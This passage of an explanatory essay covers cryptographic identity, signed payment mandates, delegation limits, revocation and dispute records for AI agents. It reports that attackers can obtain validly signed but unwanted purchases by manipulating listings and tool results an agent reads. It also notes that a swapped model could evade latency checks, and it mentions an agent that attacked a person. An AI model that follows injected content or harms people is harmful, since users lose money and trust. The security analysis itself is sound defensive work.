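*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent generates its own keys, as Crispo and Christianson recommended. The agent's public key produces a *decentralised identifier*, a name that no central registrar has to issue. The owner then signs a credential that permits the agent to do something specific for a limited time, such as make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. A blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite, records who owns the agent.

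They also try to prove which model the agent is running. The agent registers a fingerprint of its model's weights, and the system watches for behaviour that doesn't fit. In their worked example, a trading agent normally responds in about 200 milliseconds. When it starts taking 280, the system alerts the owner that somebody may have swapped the model. This is fairly weak evidence, because a busy network can also slow an agent down, and a substitute that stayed within 45 milliseconds of the usual time would pass the test. *AgentDID* (Xu, 2026) takes a more direct approach and lets the other party, when it meets the agent, challenge it to prove the conditions it is running under.

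An identifier that an agent makes for itself shows only that the agent has the matching key. *AIP* (2026), a rival proposal, points out that others still need an outside reason to trust it. Websites had a similar problem until Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents have no equivalent, and nobody has both the standing and the money to create one.

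Even a perfect record of ownership doesn't guarantee compensation. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that their system can show who is liable but can't make that person pay more than the deposit they locked up in advance. If the owner is dead or has vanished, that deposit may be all that can be recovered.

### Signed shopping instructions

This work has probably advanced furthest in payments. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reported that Google released the Agent Payments Protocol in 2025 and gave it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, in April 2026. One of the alliance's new working groups aims to set clear boundaries between what a user does and what an agent does.

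The protocol replaces a general permission to shop with *mandates*, signed statements of what the user has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* explains how they work when the user is away:

1. The agent drafts an open mandate with the user's limits, such as one airline seat for at most $400. It includes the agent's own public key.
2. A separate screen, which no language model may run, shows the draft to the user for approval. The approved mandate then gets a signature.
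3. The agent finds a seat, and the airline signs the details of the offer.
4. The agent signs a closed mandate for that exact offer.
5. The airline and the payment companies check the signatures and the limits. They then return signed receipts.

The purchase and the payment have separate mandates, and both contain a fingerprint of the airline's signed offer, so nobody can attach the payment to a different purchase. If the agent tried to buy two seats at $450 each, the checks should reject the order. If the sale went through anyway, the records would show which company had ignored the limits. This would help a court decide whether the traveller, the agent's maker or the airline is responsible, since a login and a card number prove much less.

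The agent's signature on the closed mandate is separate from the user's approval, as Crispo and Christianson wanted. But the user doesn't always sign the open mandate. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond the Mandate* that a trusted agent provider can sign it with its own key after the user approves. The provider could then sign a permission the user never gave, and the user would have trouble disproving it. This reverses the flight-finder fraud, because here the agent's side forges the owner's consent.

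Aviv and colleagues also found that an attacker can often get a valid signature on a purchase the user didn't want, without forging anything. The signatures protect the mandate but not the product listings, tool results and messages that the agent read beforehand, so an attacker can manipulate those instead. They listed 48 threats and rated eight as high-risk in at least one type of system. They demonstrated all eight on their own testbed because no complete public deployment existed.

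Limits in a mandate prevent only some of this. They cap the loss, but the agent can still overpay within them. The user can also approve the wrong limits, because the agent drafts them and someone who has already approved 20 mandates that week may not notice that this one allows non-refundable tickets.

Card companies are working on the same problem. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for payments by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would let those involved in a payment see what the customer authorised the agent to do, information they don't routinely exchange today.

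### Passing permission on and taking it back

Agents increasingly delegate work to other agents, so a record has to cover more than one step. Mobile agents had this problem when they copied themselves. *A Security Model for Mobile Agent Environments Using X.509 Proxy Certificates* (Raghunathan, 2002) describes a network administrator's agent that clones itself to survey parts of a large network. Each clone gets a certificate that keeps the original limits and can add tighter ones, so a clone allowed to survey only one office can't give its own clones access to the whole company.

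Recent proposals generalise this. *APS* (2026), a July draft circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, narrows authority at each step of delegation along seven kinds of limit. It also addresses the problem that many tool logs record the last agent's call but not the chain of permissions behind it. *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), another IETF draft, uses existing parts of OAuth to record delegation chains and to test that an agent has the key belonging to its token. Such drafts are not standards and lapse after six months at most.

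| Scheme | Who has the agent's key | How authority narrows when passed on | How the owner can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crispo and Christianson's three messages | The agent chooses it and never shares it | The token covers one task; no further steps described | The token expires |
| South and colleagues' three tokens | The agent's owner controls it | The user sets limits in the token; the design centres on one step, from user to agent | Expiry, or an online revocation address |
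| Ramil and colleagues' ledger | The agent generates it | The owner sets the permission and period; no onward delegation defined | Expiry, or a revocation on the ledger |
| The July 2026 APS draft | Each agent has a signed "passport", with a separate signed link to its owner | Limits tighten at every step | Revoking one permission also revokes those that depend on it |
| Payment mandates | The agent signs with its own key, named in the open mandate | Each purchase must fit the user's limits; passing a mandate to another agent is outside the specification | Short expiry; the core specification has no procedure for cancelling early |

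Lowering the spending limit at each delegation doesn't always prevent overspending. Suppose a traveller authorises an agent to spend up to $400, and the agent authorises two helpers to spend up to $300 each. Together, the helpers can spend $600. Somebody has to keep a running total, and *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving part of the shared limit before each transaction goes ahead.

Cancelling a permission is harder than granting it, because the owner can't reliably tell everyone who might see a credential that it is no longer valid unless some central service stays in touch with them all. The owner can issue credentials that expire quickly, but an agent that works for 30 days with one-hour credentials will need 720 of them, which is inconvenient if the owner is offline. *Delegated Agent Authorization Protocol (DAAP)* (Kumar, 2026) instead proposes that the host check the credential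 online each time it is used. Cancellation then takes effect sooner, but the checking service may learn where the agent goes.

Ramil and colleagues instead delay large transactions. In their example, a trade of more than $10,000 waits about 13 minutes, and a cancellation takes about four minutes to become final. The owner therefore has roughly nine minutes to notice a bad trade and request a cancellation. That window is far longer than PocketOS had, but the delay works only for transactions that go through the ledger.

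If two managers have each authorised the same agent and one withdraws permission, it isn't obvious whether the agent should stop. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that lets it continue as long as one independent chain of permission remains. That is sensible for reading a shared calendar, but a company might want both managers' approval before the agent deletes anything.

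A common standard is still some way off. In February 2026, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, asked for views on how to identify, authorise and audit agents, and on *non-repudiation*, which prevents parties from later denying what they did. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal responses. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists the project as still seeking comments.

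### Can the person who was harmed use the record?

The stranger who lost a place in Andrew Bird's pilates class hadn't signed a token and wouldn't have received a receipt. Even a perfect record of what Bird's agent did wouldn't have helped this person unless somebody told them it existed.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined whether public documents about agents deal with this. They deliberately chose 63 documents, published since 2020, with plenty of detail about how agents run. Of these, 46 were research papers and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. One researcher recorded whether each document described various functions clearly, partially, unclearly or not at all.

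| What the document had to describe | Clearly described, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 |
| Logs or other traces of what it did | 37 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 |
| A pause or check before a consequential action | 6 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way to challenge an action and get a review or remedy | 1 |

Only one document included a clear way to challenge an action, and it was about designing AI systems in general, not about a particular agent. Another 28 described a procedure partially. For example, some mentioned a feedback form but not who would review complaints. Shi and DiFranzo didn't count notices to affected people separately, but they found that documents recognising effects on outsiders usually had no procedure for notifying those outsiders.

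These figures describe the contents of documents and don't measure what happens to people. A research paper about a coding agent has little reason to include a complaints procedure, and a company may describe its own in its terms of service or keep it internal. Nobody independently checked how the documents were coded, and the sample isn't representative. Still, the difference between 37 and 1 is large, and it fits the design of the payment protocol, which specifies in detail how to verify mandates in a dispute but leaves the dispute procedure to others.

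Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each consequential action an identifier that an affected person can quote. The gym could have sent the stranger a message with a reference number, the reason for the cancellation and somewhere to object. The message would have cost very little and would probably have helped more than cryptographic proof of which key Bird's agent had used.

### How much to record

Better records can also expose people. A full trace of an office agent may contain passwords, colleagues' messages and customers' addresses, and an employer could use it to monitor staff. Shopping mandates have to last long enough for disputes, and according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, somebody may need to check a mandate months after the purchase. A payment company could therefore build up a detailed history of what a customer wanted, including things they never bought.

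Some of this conflict is avoidable, because proving one fact doesn't require disclosing everything else. The payment protocol lets agents reveal only the parts of a mandate that the recipient needs to check. An airline that saw the traveller's limit, for example, could charge just under it. *Zero-knowledge proofs*, a cryptographic method, can prove that a price is below the limit without revealing the limit. These proofs can also prevent two shops from discovering that they dealt with the same agent.

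That last feature protects privacy but can make a harmful agent harder to trace. The owner of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, stayed anonymous, and credentials that nobody could link would have helped such an owner hide. As a reasonable compromise, an identity provider could hold the owner's name and release it only on a court's order. Hosts would see a credential without a name, but a victim could still sue the owner. The provider would become an attractive target for hackers and governments, so it should keep as few records as possible of where each agent went.

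Permanent public ledgers seem a poor choice for most of this information. Ramil and colleagues keep sensitive data off the blockchain, but they admit that publishing an agent's performance could let competitors work out its trading strategy. Ordinary purchases probably need only a signed mandate and receipt, which the parties delete once the complaint period ends. An agent that can delete a company's data should have a fuller log, held by someone other than the agent's owner or host.

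### Staged disputes

Researchers have tested these schemes mostly by attacking the software. The most useful trial would test whether people can identify the right culprit from the records. Organisers could stage several hundred incidents at shops and cloud companies that agreed to take part. In some, the owner would forge the agent's request. In others, a host would copy the agent's key or process an order twice, a provider would invent the user's consent, or a web page would deceive the agent. In still others, the agent would follow its instructions and the owner would falsely deny giving them.

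One group of arbitrators would get the records and the parties' conflicting stories, but would not be told what actually happened. A second group would judge the same incidents from ordinary account logs. The organisers would count how often each group blamed the right party, how often it blamed an innocent one, and how much unrelated private information it had to read. They would also ask people playing the role of harmed strangers to find out whom to complain to.

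If signed records raised the share of correct answers from 50% to 95% when owners lied, courts and insurers could rely on them in disputes between owners and makers. If arbitrators still couldn't tell a deceived agent from a faulty one, they would need evidence of what the agent had read, which delegation tokens don't contain. If most of the harmed strangers never found anyone to complain to, hosts should start notifying them before anyone spends more on cryptography.
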